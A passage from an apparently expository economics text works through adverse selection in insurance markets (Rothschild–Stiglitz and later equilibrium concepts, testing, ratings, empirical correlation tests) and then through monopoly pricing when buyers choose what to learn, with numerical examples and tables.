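Suppose every customer has an income of 100 and would lose 64 in an accident. High risks have an accident with probability 0.5 and low risks with probability 0.1. They are otherwise identical, and their utility is the square root of income. Under a contract, a customer pays a premium P and receives cover C after an accident, so their income is 100 − P without an accident and 36 − P + C after one. The insurer's expected profit on a customer with accident probability p is P − pC.

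Each customer buys at most one contract. A set of contracts is an equilibrium if every contract in it at least breaks even and any contract outside it would lose money if a company offered it. Each company assumes its rivals will not change their offers.

If companies could see each customer's risk, competition would drive the premium down to pC. Writing W₁ for income without an accident and W₂ for income after one, the contracts that break even for a given type then lie on the line

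(1 − p) W₁ + p W₂ = 100 − 64p

All the contracts on this line give the same mean income, so partial cover is a mean-preserving spread of full cover, and risk-averse customers choose full cover. High risks would have an income of 68 with certainty, and low risks 93.6.

Companies that cannot tell high risks from low risks cannot offer both of these contracts. High risks would buy the one meant for low risks, which gives full cover for 6.4, and the company would lose 25.6 on each of them.

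### Why no pooling contract survives

A single contract for everybody would have to break even. If it lost money, companies would withdraw it, and if it made money, a rival could attract all the customers with slightly better terms.

If 5 percent of customers are high risks, the average accident probability is 0.12. Low risks' preferred break-even pooling contract then offers cover of 31.7 for a premium of 3.80. An entrant can offer cover of 25.7 for 2.80. Low risks switch because their expected utility rises from 9.627 to 9.640, while high risks stay because theirs would fall from 8.90 to 8.77. The entrant earns 0.23 per customer, and the original insurer, left with only high risks, loses 12.0 on each.

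An entrant can draw the low risks away from any pooling contract. If low risks have a 10% chance of an accident and high risks have a 50% chance, then at any given contract low risks will give up nine times as much income after an accident as high risks will, in return for one more unit of income without an accident. A contract with slightly less cover and a suitably lower premium therefore attracts only the low risks. The entrant gains a lot by avoiding the high risks and has to cut its price only slightly.

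### Finding the separating pair

The contracts in an equilibrium must therefore differ, and each must break even on the people who buy it. A modeller can find the only possible pair as follows:

- Give high risks full cover at their own fair price. In the example, this leaves them with a certain 68.
- Move along the low risks' zero-profit line, adding cover until high risks are indifferent between that contract and their own.

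On the low risks' line the premium is a tenth of the cover, so cover of 10P raises income after an accident by 9P. High risks are indifferent when

½√(100 − P) + ½√(36 + 9P) = √68

which gives P = 0.74 and cover of 7.4. Low risks end up with 99.3 without an accident and 42.6 after one. More cover at this price would attract high risks, and less would only make low risks worse off.

Low risks still have a mean income of 93.6, but their income is now a spread of the certain 93.6 they would have if insurers could see their risk. They value it as much as a certain 92.5, so separation costs them about 1.1. They value having no insurance as much as a certain 92.2, so the contract gives them only about a quarter of the benefit of full cover.

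High risks gain nothing from this loss, since they get 68 whether or not there are low risks in the market. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high risks admitted their type, low risks could have full cover and nobody would be worse off.

### When the pair is not an equilibrium

When there are few high risks, low risks would rather subsidise them than bear most of their own risk, so they prefer a suitable pooling contract to the separating pair. In the example this happens when fewer than about 6 percent of customers are high risks. An entrant can then upset the pair with a pooling contract, but another entrant can upset any pooling contract, so no equilibrium exists.

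A pooling contract upsets the separating pair of contracts when the share of high risks is below a threshold, which rises as the two types become more alike. If high risks had an accident probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be about 16 percent of customers. Pooling never benefits risk-neutral customers and always benefits infinitely risk-averse ones. With a continuous range of accident probabilities there is never an equilibrium, because some customers always have probabilities close enough together to make pooling worthwhile.

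Rothschild and Stiglitz found no simple intuition for this, but they offer a suggestion based on a note by Frank Hahn. What a company learns from a customer's choice depends on the other contracts on offer. An entrant uses the information that existing contracts produce, but ignores that its entry will drive those contracts out.

The analysis so far assumes that each company offers only one contract. This restriction matters because a company can benefit from keeping a contract that loses money if it draws high risks away from a profitable one. Rothschild and Stiglitz realised this only after first thinking the restriction was harmless, because they had assumed that a company would drop any contract that lost money.

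Suppose 7 percent of customers are high risks, so no single pooling contract can profitably draw customers away from the separating pair. A company could still offer two contracts that together break even: full cover at a premium of 28.0, which loses 4.0 on each high risk, and cover of 15.8 at a premium of 1.88, which earns 0.30 on each low risk. High risks would get 72.0 instead of 68, and low risks would value their contract at 92.57 instead of 92.54. With slightly less generous terms, the company would make a profit and still attract everybody.

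The table shows how much low risks value the best available contract of each kind, as a certain income.

| High risks | Separating pair | Best pooling contract | Best pair, subsidy allowed | Does the separating pair survive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 92.54 | 92.67 | 92.72 | No |
| 7% | 92.54 | 92.45 | 92.57 | Only if each company offers one contract |
| 10% | 92.54 | 92.25 | 92.54 | Yes |

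A pair of contracts in which low risks subsidise high risks will draw customers away from the separating pair when fewer than about 8.6 percent of customers are high risks. Above that share, any subsidy costs low risks more than the extra cover is worth to them.

### Replies that change how companies behave

Charles Wilson proposed that a company should expect its rivals to withdraw contracts that start losing money. Under this assumption, a pooling contract can survive competition. When the entrant in the earlier example attracts the low risks, the original contract loses money and is withdrawn. High risks then buy the entrant's contract too, and it loses 0.28 per customer. A company that foresees this does not enter. If low risks prefer their favorite pooling contract to the separating pair, that pooling contract is the outcome.

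Hajime Miyazaki and Michael Spence extended this idea to companies that offer several contracts. The outcome is the best subsidised pair of contracts when a subsidy helps both types, and the separating pair otherwise.

John Riley assumed instead that rivals respond to entry by adding contracts. An insurer considering entry with a pooling contract would expect a rival to attract its low risks and leave it with the high risks, so it stays out. The separating pair of contracts therefore survives whatever the share of high risks.

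Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017), in *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection*, reach the same pair without modelling reactions. Companies and customers take prices as given, and each contract's price equals the average cost of its buyers. To set prices for contracts that nobody buys, they add a few imaginary customers who buy each contract and cost nothing to insure, then let their number shrink to zero. An equilibrium always exists, even if customers differ in several ways.

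In the running example, low risks would pay up to 3.73 for cover of 30, which costs only 3.00 to supply to them. But as the price falls from a high level, high risks start buying at 13.94. Covering each of them costs 15, so the price can fall no further and never reaches the level at which low risks would buy.

This equilibrium is also the limit of a model in which companies sell slightly different products and each can serve only a small part of the market. A pooling contract can upset the separating pair only if it attracts everybody at once, which no entrant in this model can do.

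These replies lead to different predictions. Gemmo, Kubitza and Rothschild (2018), in *The Existence of the Miyazaki-Wilson-Spence Equilibrium with Continuous Type Distributions*, point out that under Riley's approach the whole market closes if even a tiny group of customers is certain to have an accident. Any contract that pays out more than its premium attracts this group, so no contract can separate them from the rest. In the example, high risks would fall from 68 to the equivalent of 64, even if only one customer in a million were certain to have an accident. Under the Miyazaki–Wilson–Spence approach, the other customers subsidise this group at almost no cost to themselves.

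Azevedo and Gottlieb accept that their outcome for two types is odd, because it doesn't depend on the share of high risks while that share is above zero, but low risks jump to full cover when it reaches zero. They attribute this partly to the artificial assumption of two types, and show that under certain conditions small changes in a richer market generally have small effects. They don't claim to settle which reply is right for the two-type case, so a modeller with two types and few high risks should report both outcomes.

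Their calibrated health-insurance model also shows why it matters that the contracts on offer can change. When the government requires everybody to buy at least 60 percent cover, about 85 percent of customers buy exactly the minimum. Customers who are cheap to insure enter the 60 percent plan and lower its price, so some people with more generous plans reduce their cover.

### When customers can hold several policies

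Rothschild and Stiglitz defend the rule of one contract per customer by noting that many policies are void if the customer has another, or cover only losses that no other policy pays for. The rule does not fit every market. Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2014), in *Multiple Contracting in Insurance Markets*, report that 92 percent of people in France have both compulsory and private health cover, and that about a quarter of Americans with life insurance have more than one policy.

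The separating pair of contracts fails without this rule. A high risk can buy the low-risk contract and then insure the rest of her loss at her fair price of 0.5 per unit of coverage, which leaves her with 70.9 for sure instead of 68. The insurer then loses an average of 2.9 on each high risk who buys the low-risk contract.

Attar and colleagues find that the market then sells cover in layers. Everyone buys the same basic cover, priced at the average cost of covering all customers, and high risks add a second policy priced at the cost of covering high risks alone. If 5 percent of customers are high risks, everyone buys basic cover of 31.7 for a premium of 3.80, and high risks pay another 16.2 to cover the remaining 32.3. This result holds only if each company sells a single contract. A company that sold two could attract the low risks and leave its rivals to sell basic cover to the high risks.

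In *Bilateral Information Disclosure in Adverse Selection Markets with Nonexclusive Competition*, Kosenko, Stiglitz and Yun (2022) reach the same allocation by letting companies and customers choose what to disclose about purchases. Companies selling basic cover must share enough information to stop high risks from buying too much of it. But if an entrant could also see what its customers hold, it could sell only to people with no other policy and attract just the low risks.

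*Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, 2018) shows that secret top-up policies alone do not protect the pooling contract. In the example, high risks would have 78.0 if they topped up the entrant's contract and 80.0 if they topped up the original, so they would still avoid the entrant. The entrant fails only if high risks can hold both contracts.

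The solution is for customers to tell each company who their other insurers are, and for the company to share what it knows only with companies the customer did not name. Customers then have no reason to hide one basic policy from another basic insurer, but an entrant cannot check what its buyers hold. High risks therefore buy its contract on top of basic cover, and it loses money. Kosenko and colleagues show that this equilibrium exists under mild conditions, even when risk aversion differs between the two types in a way that invalidates the 1976 argument.

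The table compares the replies when 5 percent of customers are high risks.

| Reply | Low risk, no accident | Low risk, accident | Value to low risk | Value to high risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riley; Azevedo and Gottlieb | 99.3 | 42.6 | 92.54 | 68.0 |
| Wilson | 96.2 | 63.9 | 92.67 | 79.2 |
| Miyazaki, Wilson and Spence | 96.7 | 60.5 | 92.72 | 77.5 |
| Several policies; chosen disclosure | 96.2 | 63.9 | 92.67 | 80.0 |

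Which reply is right matters little to low risks, whose values differ by less than 0.2, but it matters a great deal to high risks. The comparison also depends on the share of high risks. If high risks make up more than about 14 percent of customers, low risks buy no insurance in the market with several policies, whereas the separating pair would still give them cover of 7.4.

### Customers who decide whether to be tested

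All these replies assume that customers know their own risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that customers need only an unbiased estimate, meaning that people who estimate their accident probability at p have accidents with frequency p. Expected utility is linear in the accident probability, so a customer's type is her posterior mean accident probability. But a customer who can choose a test also chooses how well she knows her risk.

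Suppose 10 percent of people are high risks but nobody knows who they are. As far as anyone can tell, each person has an accident probability of 0.14, and competing companies offer full cover for 8.96, leaving each customer with a certain 91.04. If people take a free test and insurers see the result, high risks end up with 68 and low risks with 93.6. These incomes still average 91.04, but the test adds a mean-preserving spread, so before the test the prospect is worth the same as a certain 90.86. If insurers know who took the test but not the result, they offer tested customers the pair of separating contracts from the 1976 paper, which before the test is worth only 89.92. Both values are below 91.04, so nobody wants to be tested in either case.

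If insurers cannot tell who took the test, a customer can take it while they still offer full cover for 8.96. She buys the cover if she is a high risk and goes without if she is a low risk, because being uninsured is then worth 92.16 to her. The test is worth about 1.0 to her in certain income, so she takes it if it costs less than that. When other customers do the same, insurers sell full cover only to high risks, at a loss, and the cheap contract disappears. Everybody then faces the separating pair of contracts and is worse off than if the test did not exist.

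Neil Doherty and Paul Thistle showed in 1996 that information about one's own risk has private value only if insurers cannot observe whether a customer has it, or if the customer can hide this. A model that takes customers' knowledge as given therefore assumes, in effect, that testing is cheap and that insurers cannot see who gets tested.

### Insurers who pay to inspect

*Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) studies how to choose a signal about another party's type, such as a job interview or internship, when the cost of the information must be weighed against the loss from adverse selection. In the insurance example, a company that can inspect customers perfectly could charge low risks 6.4 for full cover plus an inspection fee k. This leaves them with 93.6 − k, which they prefer to the separating contract if k is below about 1.1, the amount that separation costs them.

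Even rare inspection errors can lead high risks to apply. Suppose applicants pay a fee of 0.5 before the inspection, and the inspector wrongly passes some high risks. A high risk then pays 0.5 for a chance of having 93.1 instead of 67.5, so she applies if her chance of passing is above about 2 percent.

Suppose 10 percent of customers are high risks and the inspector passes one in ten of them. If everybody applies, only 1.1 percent of those who pass are high risks. That is below the 6 percent threshold, so companies competing for these customers have no equilibrium of the 1976 kind, although there was one before the inspection. Better information about customers can therefore move a market into the range where the model makes no prediction.

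Inspection can also be worthless to the insurer. Milchtaich (2026), in *Freemium Model for Information Provision*, considers a single insurer whose client does not know her own risk but knows that the insurer has investigated it. If the insurer offers her cover, she infers that the findings were good and is willing to pay less.

With 10 percent high risks, an uninformed client in the example would pay up to 10.89 for full cover that costs 8.96 on average, leaving the insurer a profit of 1.93. If the insurer learned each client's type and offered cover only to low risks, a low-risk client would pay at most 7.84 for cover costing 6.4. The insurer would then make 1.44 on nine clients in ten, or 1.30 per client on average. Milchtaich proves that no signal, even a free one, raises the insurer's profit in this setting, so the value of an inspection to an insurer depends on what the customer already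 knows.

### A designer who chooses what insurers see

In *Information design in competitive insurance markets* (Garcia and Tsur, 2021), a regulator controls what insurers know by giving each person a public rating that depends on their risk. Insurers offer only full cover, and the price for each rating equals the average cost of the people with that rating who buy. The regulator wants to maximise people's expected utility before they know their risk type, so among outcomes in which everybody buys, it prefers prices with less spread.

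Ratings that reveal nothing about buyers' risk can drive low risks out of the market. If 10 percent of buyers are high risks, the average cost is 8.96, but low risks will pay at most 7.84. Garcia and Tsur's algorithm groups the lowest-cost people with just enough of the highest-cost people to raise the group's average cost to the most the lowest-cost people will pay. It then repeats this with whoever remains. Here, it gives the better rating to all low risks and about 54 percent of high risks, and everyone with that rating pays 7.84. The other high risks pay 32.

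The table shows what each arrangement is worth to a person who does not yet know her type.

| Arrangement, 10 percent high risks | Equivalent certain income |
| --- | --- |
| Everybody fully insured at the average cost | 91.04 |
| Optimal ratings | 90.96 |
| Insurers see every type | 90.86 |
| 1976 separating pair | 89.92 |
| Insurers see nothing and sell only full cover | 89.58 |

The optimal ratings recover most of the possible gain by giving insurers only partial information. Garcia and Tsur prove that full disclosure is never optimal in their model and that the optimal rating system is unique.

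They apply this to American law, which has restricted insurers' use of genetic information since 2008. Their results suggest that such restrictions are more likely to raise welfare in markets where most people buy insurance anyway. As people learn more about their own health, prices should depend more on the available data, because low risks who know their type will otherwise leave. The calculation leaves out any effect of the ratings on people's willingness to be tested.

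### Evidence from insurance records

In the 1976 model, people who buy more cover have more accidents. In the example, with 10 percent high risks, the correlation between buying full cover and having an accident would be 0.35. *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2000) tests this prediction with data on contracts and accidents in French car insurance. Chiappori and Salanié predicted each driver's choice of cover and chance of an accident from everything the insurer observes, then checked whether the unexplained parts were correlated. They found no evidence of a correlation.

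A test for correlation between cover and accidents must control for what the insurer observes. Suppose that a tenth of drivers are young, that half of young drivers and a tenth of older ones have an accident, and that 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old buy full cover for reasons unrelated to their own risk. Among all drivers, 22 percent of those with full cover have an accident, compared with 11 percent of the others. But the insurer sees each driver's age, and within each age group cover and accidents are uncorrelated. One early study of car insurance reported a positive correlation, and later researchers using similar data from a Canadian insurer found that it disappeared once they allowed for non-linear pricing.

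Finding no correlation between coverage and accidents is stronger evidence against large differences in private risk than against small ones. If high risks had an accident probability of 0.12 and low risks 0.10, the correlation would be 0.02, and a researcher would need data on about 10,000 drivers for an estimate of that size to be two standard errors from zero.

Later work on car insurance gives mixed results:

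- Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, extended the prediction to competitive markets in general and to markets where insurers know customers' risk aversion. They found a positive correlation in a French dataset, along with signs of market power.
- In Danish data, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen found a significant correlation when they measured cover relative to the premium, but not when they measured it in money.
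- Spindler, Winter and Hagmayer (2012) found that the extent of asymmetric information in Germany depended on the level of cover and the specific risk insured.

Researchers have found that people with more cover are higher risks in health insurance and annuities, but lower risks in life insurance and in Medigap, the private cover that supplements Medicare for older Americans. They found no significant correlation between cover and risk in long-term care insurance.

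A positive correlation between cover and accidents does not prove that customers had private information about their risk when they bought, because people with more cover may take less care. Customers can also have private information when the correlation is zero or negative, since cautious people may buy more cover and have fewer accidents. New drivers may not know their own risk, in which case the assumption that customers know it at no cost fails before they choose a contract.

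The records can also mislead if customers hold several policies. Under the pricing that Attar and colleagues describe, with 3 percent high risks in the running example, everybody buys basic cover of 42.7 and high risks add a second policy of 21.3. Customers with more total cover have more accidents, as in the 1976 model. But an insurer's files list each policy separately, and the accident rate is 11 percent for the larger policy and 50 percent for the smaller one. A researcher with data from a single insurer would therefore see fewer accidents on larger policies.

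## Setting prices for buyers who choose what to learn

A shopper who reads reviews can change the price a seller sets, just as an insurance customer who takes a test can change the contracts that companies offer. Suppose a seller has one item, which costs him nothing to supply, and names a price to a single risk-neutral buyer. At first she knows only the probability distribution of the item's value to her.

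After receiving a signal, the buyer purchases the good if the posterior mean of her value for it is at least the price. This posterior mean is her type, and its distribution determines the probability of a sale at each price. By Rothschild and Stiglitz's 1970 theorem, the distributions she can choose are the mean-preserving contractions of the prior, so choosing what to learn means choosing one of the demand curves they generate.

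### The best signal for the buyer

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, found the signal that is best for the buyer when the seller knows which signal she uses but does not see its message. Their example is an app that collects customer reviews, because shops know what customers can learn from it.

Suppose the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If she learns nothing, the seller charges 0.5 and takes the whole gain from trade. If she learns the exact value, a price of p sells with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns p(1 − p) and again charges 0.5. He earns 0.25 and she gets 0.125. Another 0.125 is lost because she doesn't buy half the time.

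The buyer can do better by learning less. Suppose she learns only whether the value is above 0.618. Her posterior mean is then 0.809 with probability 0.382, and 0.309 otherwise. The seller earns 0.382 × 0.809 = 0.309 by charging 0.809, and the same by charging 0.309, because she then always buys. If he charges the lower price, her expected surplus is 0.5 − 0.309 = 0.191.

With more messages, the price can fall further. Suppose the lowest posterior mean is π, so a price of π always sells. The seller is willing to charge π only if no higher price s earns more, which means that the probability of a posterior mean of s or more can't exceed π/s. The best signal makes this probability exactly π/s at every s up to a maximum B:

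G(s) = 1 − π/s for s from π up to B, with the remaining probability, π/B, at B

The seller then earns π at every price from π to B. Economists call this kind of demand unit-elastic. The posterior means must average 0.5, so

π × (1 + ln(B/π)) = 0.5

A lower π requires a higher B. If the mean were the only constraint, π could fall to 0.187, where B reaches 1. But the distribution must also pass the integral test against the uniform prior:

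x − π − π ln(x/π) ≤ x²/2 for every x from π to B

The left side is the running integral of G, and the right side is the running integral of the prior. The test is tightest at the upper of the two points where the CDFs cross, x = (1 + √(1 − 4π))/2. At π = 0.187 the test fails there by about 0.02. The lowest π that passes is 0.2037, which gives B = 0.87. The test then binds at x = 0.715, so no message mixes values below 0.715 with values above it.

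| What the buyer learns | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Lost gain from trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The exact value | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Whether it is above 0.618 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 |
| The best signal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

To see that no signal does better, let π be the seller's profit from an arbitrary signal. No price earns him more than π, so the probability of a posterior mean of s or more is at most π/s. The unit-elastic distribution with the same mean and the same π therefore has a CDF no higher than the original below B and no lower from B onwards. This makes it a mean-preserving contraction of the original, so a signal can produce it. With that signal, the buyer always buys at π and gets the mean minus π, which is at least what she had before. The best signal is therefore the unit-elastic one with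 the lowest feasible π.

This argument also shows that no signal can leave the seller with less than 0.2037. Roesler and Szentes use this to show that signals can produce exactly those divisions of the gains in which the buyer gets at least 0, the seller gets at least 0.2037 and the total is at most 0.5.

With the best signal, the buyer buys whatever the message is, so the signal doesn't help her decide. About a fifth of the time she pays more than the item is worth to her. She benefits from the signal only through its effect on the price, so the seller must know about the signal before he sets the price. He must also choose the lowest of his equally profitable prices. The buyer can ensure this by choosing a slightly different signal that makes the lowest price strictly the best for him, while giving up almost none of her gain.

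### When the seller cannot see what the buyer chose to learn

Buyers often research a mechanic, a contractor or a bond before getting a quote from a seller who doesn't know how much they learned. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) models this case. The buyer chooses a signal without seeing the price, the seller chooses a price without seeing the signal, and in equilibrium each choice is a best response to the other.

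The outcome with a price of 0.2037 is then no longer an equilibrium. A buyer who expected that price would want to know whether her value was below it, and the best signal from the previous model doesn't reveal this. When information is free, she has no reason to learn more than a signal reveals only if the integral test binds at the price she expects. The slack in the test at that price equals what she would gain by learning everything else.

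Learning the exact value always satisfies this condition, so there is an equilibrium with full information and a price of 0.5. The unit-elastic signal satisfies it only at a price of 0.715. The seller is willing to charge that price because every price from 0.2037 to 0.87 earns him the same profit, 0.204. The buyer gets only 0.041 in this equilibrium, but would get 0.296 from the same signal if the seller saw it and charged 0.2037.

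There are many other equilibria between these two. For each profit π between 0.2037 and 0.25, there is one with a price of (1 + √(1 − 4π))/2. The seller and the buyer rank the equilibria the same way, because both get less when the price is higher. Both do best in the full-information equilibrium and worst in the one with the unit-elastic signal.

Ravid and colleagues' main result is that as the cost of information falls to zero, equilibria approach the worst equilibrium of the free case. A modeller who assumes free information would probably pick the best equilibrium, since a buyer can never lose by learning everything for free, but this choice is wrong if information costs anything at all.

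### Why a tiny cost makes such a difference

If the seller charged a fixed price, the buyer would learn only enough to decide whether to buy, so her signal would have two messages. The seller's best price would then be one of the two posterior means. At the lower one the buyer would always buy, and at the higher one she would gain nothing from buying. Either way the information would be of no use to her, and since learning is costly, she would do better not to learn. So if the buyer learns anything in equilibrium, the price must be random.

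If the seller never set a price between two of the buyer's posterior means, she could merge the two messages that lead to them, which would save money without reducing her gain from trade. The seller must therefore randomize over every price between her lowest and highest posterior means, and he is willing to do that only if all these prices earn the same expected revenue. This makes her demand unit-elastic over that range at every positive cost of information.

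As the cost of information falls to zero, the buyer's signal still produces unit-elastic demand, and its limit must be an equilibrium signal when information is free. The worst free-information equilibrium is the only one with unit-elastic demand, so the buyer's signal converges to the one in that equilibrium.

The table shows results for uniform values when a signal costs κ times the variance of the posterior means. The buyer's gain is net of the cost of information.

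| κ | Prices | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Uniform from 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | Uniform from 0.20 to 0.87 | 0.204 | 0.066 |
| 0.37 | 0.715 half the time, otherwise uniform from 0.20 to 0.87 | 0.204 | 0.053 |
| Just above 0 | Almost always 0.715 | 0.204 | 0.041 |
| 0, buyer learns the exact value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Over this range, the buyer is worse off when information gets cheaper. The signal is the same in the three rows from 0.75 down to just above 0, but the seller charges the high price of 0.715 more and more often.

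### Where the vanishing-cost result applies

The order of events is essential. If the buyer saw the price first, she could learn at almost no cost whether her value was above it. The seller would then face nearly the same demand as with full information and would charge about 0.5.

The result also requires that the buyer save something at the margin by merging two messages. Ravid and colleagues first assume that the cost changes smoothly with the signal, then show that a weaker assumption is enough. Their result holds for any continuous posterior-separable cost, including entropy cost, which is not smooth in their sense. It doesn't cover a buyer who can learn for free up to a fixed capacity, because she saves nothing by merging messages.

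They assume that the seller's marginal revenue falls steadily as he sells to buyers with lower values, as it does when values are uniform. Without this assumption, the seller still earns the lowest profit that any signal allows, but the buyer may not get her worst outcome.

The harm from a tiny cost of information depends on the seller's supply cost and the range of values. Suppose the item costs the seller 0.6 to supply, which is more than its average value of 0.5. If the buyer is fully informed, he charges 0.8, sells a fifth of the time and earns 0.04, and she gets 0.02. If information has a tiny cost, she learns nothing and never buys. But if supply is free and values are uniform between 0.5 and 1, the seller charges 0.5 and always sells, even to a fully informed buyer. There is then only one equilibrium outcome when information is free, and a small cost of information makes almost no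 difference. The assumption that information is free therefore needs a defence if a fully informed market would leave some buyers out.

Ravid and colleagues suggest that their model could explain why experienced traders get better terms than novices, even when the novices could easily look up what they need. They cite a finding that traders who had traded more often got better prices for the same corporate bond on the same day. The finding fits the model, but frequent traders may also get better prices for other reasons, such as their value to a dealer as customers.

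Timing matters in a similar way when the seller has several goods. Pernoud and Yang (2026), in *Bundling against Learning*, study a buyer who can learn one weighted sum of her values for free. In their example there are two goods, each worth 2 on average. If she learned the difference between the two values, her estimates would always add up to 4, so the seller would offer only the bundle, at a price of 4, and leave her no surplus. Information about the difference is useless when she can only buy both, so she would switch to learning the sum. In equilibrium she learns the sum, and the bundle costs 3.13. More generally, the buyer in their model always learns something that moves her estimates for all the goods in the same direction. If she could commit to a signal before the seller chose his prices, she might do better by learning about differences.

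### Menus of quality when learning is costly

Many sellers offer several versions of a product. In the standard model, which Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen published in 1978, each buyer already knows how much she values quality. The seller makes the cheaper versions worse than would be efficient, so that buyers with high values don't choose them. Buyers with the highest value get the efficient quality, which economists call "no distortion at the top".

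In *Monopoly, Quality, and Costly Information* (2022), Mensch, Ravid and Thereze change one assumption by having the buyer see the menu without knowing her value and then choose what to learn about it, at a posterior-mean separable cost.

Suppose a unit of quality is worth 0.1 or 0.9 to the buyer with equal odds, quality q costs the seller q²/2 to produce, and a signal again costs κ times the variance of the posterior means. If κ is large, the seller prefers that she learn nothing. The efficient quality for her average value is 0.5, and he would like to sell it to her for 0.25. But at that price she gains nothing from buying without a signal, so she would do better to learn a little and refuse to buy after bad news. To prevent this, he has to offer a discount of q²/(4κ). The discount rises with quality, so he lowers quality to κ/(1 + 2κ). At κ = 2 he sells a quality of 0.4 for 0.18. Quality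 is below the efficient level because the buyer could acquire private information, even though neither side has any.

| κ | Buyer learns | Quality sold | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The exact value | 0.9, to the high type only | 0.81 | 0.203 | 0 |
| 0.05 | The exact value | 0.9, to the high type only | 0.778 | 0.187 | 0.008 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
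| 4.5 | Nothing | 0.45 | 0.214 | 0.113 | 0.011 |

The buyer is better off when learning has a small cost than when it is free. At a price of 0.81 she gains nothing even if her value is high, so she would not pay to find out. The seller needs her to learn, so he cuts the price. He has to cut it by more than enough to cover her cost, because otherwise she would save money by learning less. When the cost is already high, raising it further helps the seller and hurts the buyer, because her threat to learn becomes weaker. Mensch and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the cost is high enough. They also prove that at low costs the seller always loses as the cost rises, provided there are finitely many values and a regularity condition holds. The buyer always gains at low costs if there are two possible values, but she can lose if there are more.

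Their main result is that every buyer gets less than the efficient quality unless her message makes her certain that she has the highest possible value. To make it worthwhile for the buyer to distinguish two posterior means, the seller has to offer qualities that differ by at least 2κ times the distance between the means. In the example, a message that reveals the value of 0.9 must come with another message whose mean is below 0.5, so the gap in quality must exceed 0.8κ. Once κ reaches 1.125, the gap would have to be larger than 0.9, the efficient quality for the high type. The seller would then be producing quality that costs more than it is worth, so he stops trying to reveal the high value.

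Between the extremes, the seller may want the buyer's signal to have two possible messages, each of which leaves her uncertain. Suppose he makes the low message slightly better news and the high message slightly worse. He earns more on the low message because that buyer's quality was too low, and he can keep the gain created by the increase in her value. If the original signal was optimal, he must lose at least as much on the high message, which by the same reasoning happens only if that buyer's quality was also too low. Mensch and colleagues give an example with a production cost of q³/3 in which both qualities are below the efficient level over a range of κ.

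The need for large gaps in quality also limits the number of versions. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and buyers know them, the seller offers a continuous range of qualities, 2θ − 1 for every value θ above one half. When learning is costly, a signal that tells the buyer whether her value is above some cutoff always produces posterior means 0.5 apart, so it requires a gap in quality of at least κ. The highest efficient quality here is 1, so no such signal is worth inducing if κ is above 1. Mensch and colleagues prove that the seller then needs at most two versions. In this example he needs only one, with the quality κ/(1 + 2κ) calculated above.

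A researcher who assumes that buyers know their values may wrongly conclude that the best version of a product has the efficient quality. The size of the error depends on the cost function. When there are two possible values, assuming a posterior-mean separable cost is no stricter than assuming posterior separability. With more than two, the assumption is hard to defend for most investigations. Mensch and colleagues say that their proof of simple menus doesn't extend to smooth costs that are not linear in the distribution of posterior means.

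### Buyers who rely on an adviser

Buyers also get information from reviewers, consultants and influencers, who may have interests of their own. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2026) studies an adviser who sees the seller's menu and then commits to a signal for the buyer. The adviser cares about the buyer's gain plus b times the quality the buyer purchases, so b measures the adviser's bias towards expensive versions.

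Suppose again that values are uniform and quality q costs q²/2. If the seller could choose what buyers learn, as in the model by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, he would sell one version of quality 2/3 at a price of 4/9 and tell buyers only whether their value was above 1/3. Buyers above 1/3 have an average value of 2/3, so they are just willing to buy. The seller earns 0.148 and buyers gain nothing.

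An adviser wants a buyer with value θ to buy this version if (θ + b) × 2/3 is at least 4/9, which means θ is at least 2/3 − b. If b is 1/3 or more, the adviser wants at least as many people to buy as the seller does but can't persuade any more of them, so the outcome is the same as if the seller informed buyers. If b is 0.1, the adviser recommends the product only to buyers with values above 0.57. If the seller kept the same version and price, his profit would fall to 0.096 and buyers would gain 0.034.

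The seller responds by adding cheaper versions for some of the buyers the adviser has turned away. Kyriazis and Lou find that the number of versions grows as the bias shrinks. An unbiased adviser tells buyers all they need to know to choose well, so the seller offers the continuous menu from the standard model. The seller then earns 0.083 and buyers gain 0.042, for a total of 0.125, which is lower than the 0.148 with the biased adviser. Buyers prefer an unbiased adviser to a very biased one, but between these extremes a smaller bias can leave them worse off.

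When buyers face high learning costs, the prediction is the opposite, and the menu shrinks to one or two versions. A modeller can't tell from a menu's short length whether buyers found it hard to learn or listened to someone who favoured the premium version.

Kyriazis (2026), in *Designing Markets for Screening*, asks which distribution of values is best for buyers when the seller can offer a menu. The designer can choose any distribution on an interval, so the answer is an upper limit on what a signal could achieve from a given prior. When buyers' interests have more weight than the seller's, everybody buys, each type gets a different quality, and a group of buyers has the highest possible value. The best distribution in the single-item problem also has a group at the top, but everybody buys the same item at the same price. With a menu, differences between buyers help them, because improving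 a cheap version forces the seller to leave more surplus to all buyers with higher values.

### Sellers who pay to learn about buyers

Sellers can buy information too, as when lenders order credit reports or insurers ask for medical histories. In *Coarse Screening* (2026), Sun and Zhang study a buyer who knows her own value and a seller who can pay to investigate it. The buyer reports a value, the seller runs a test that depends on the report, and the result determines whether the buyer gets the item and what she pays.

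The seller worries that a buyer will report a value slightly below his true one to get a better deal. If no buyer gains from this small lie, no buyer gains from a larger one either, so the test only has to distinguish the reported value from the one just above it.

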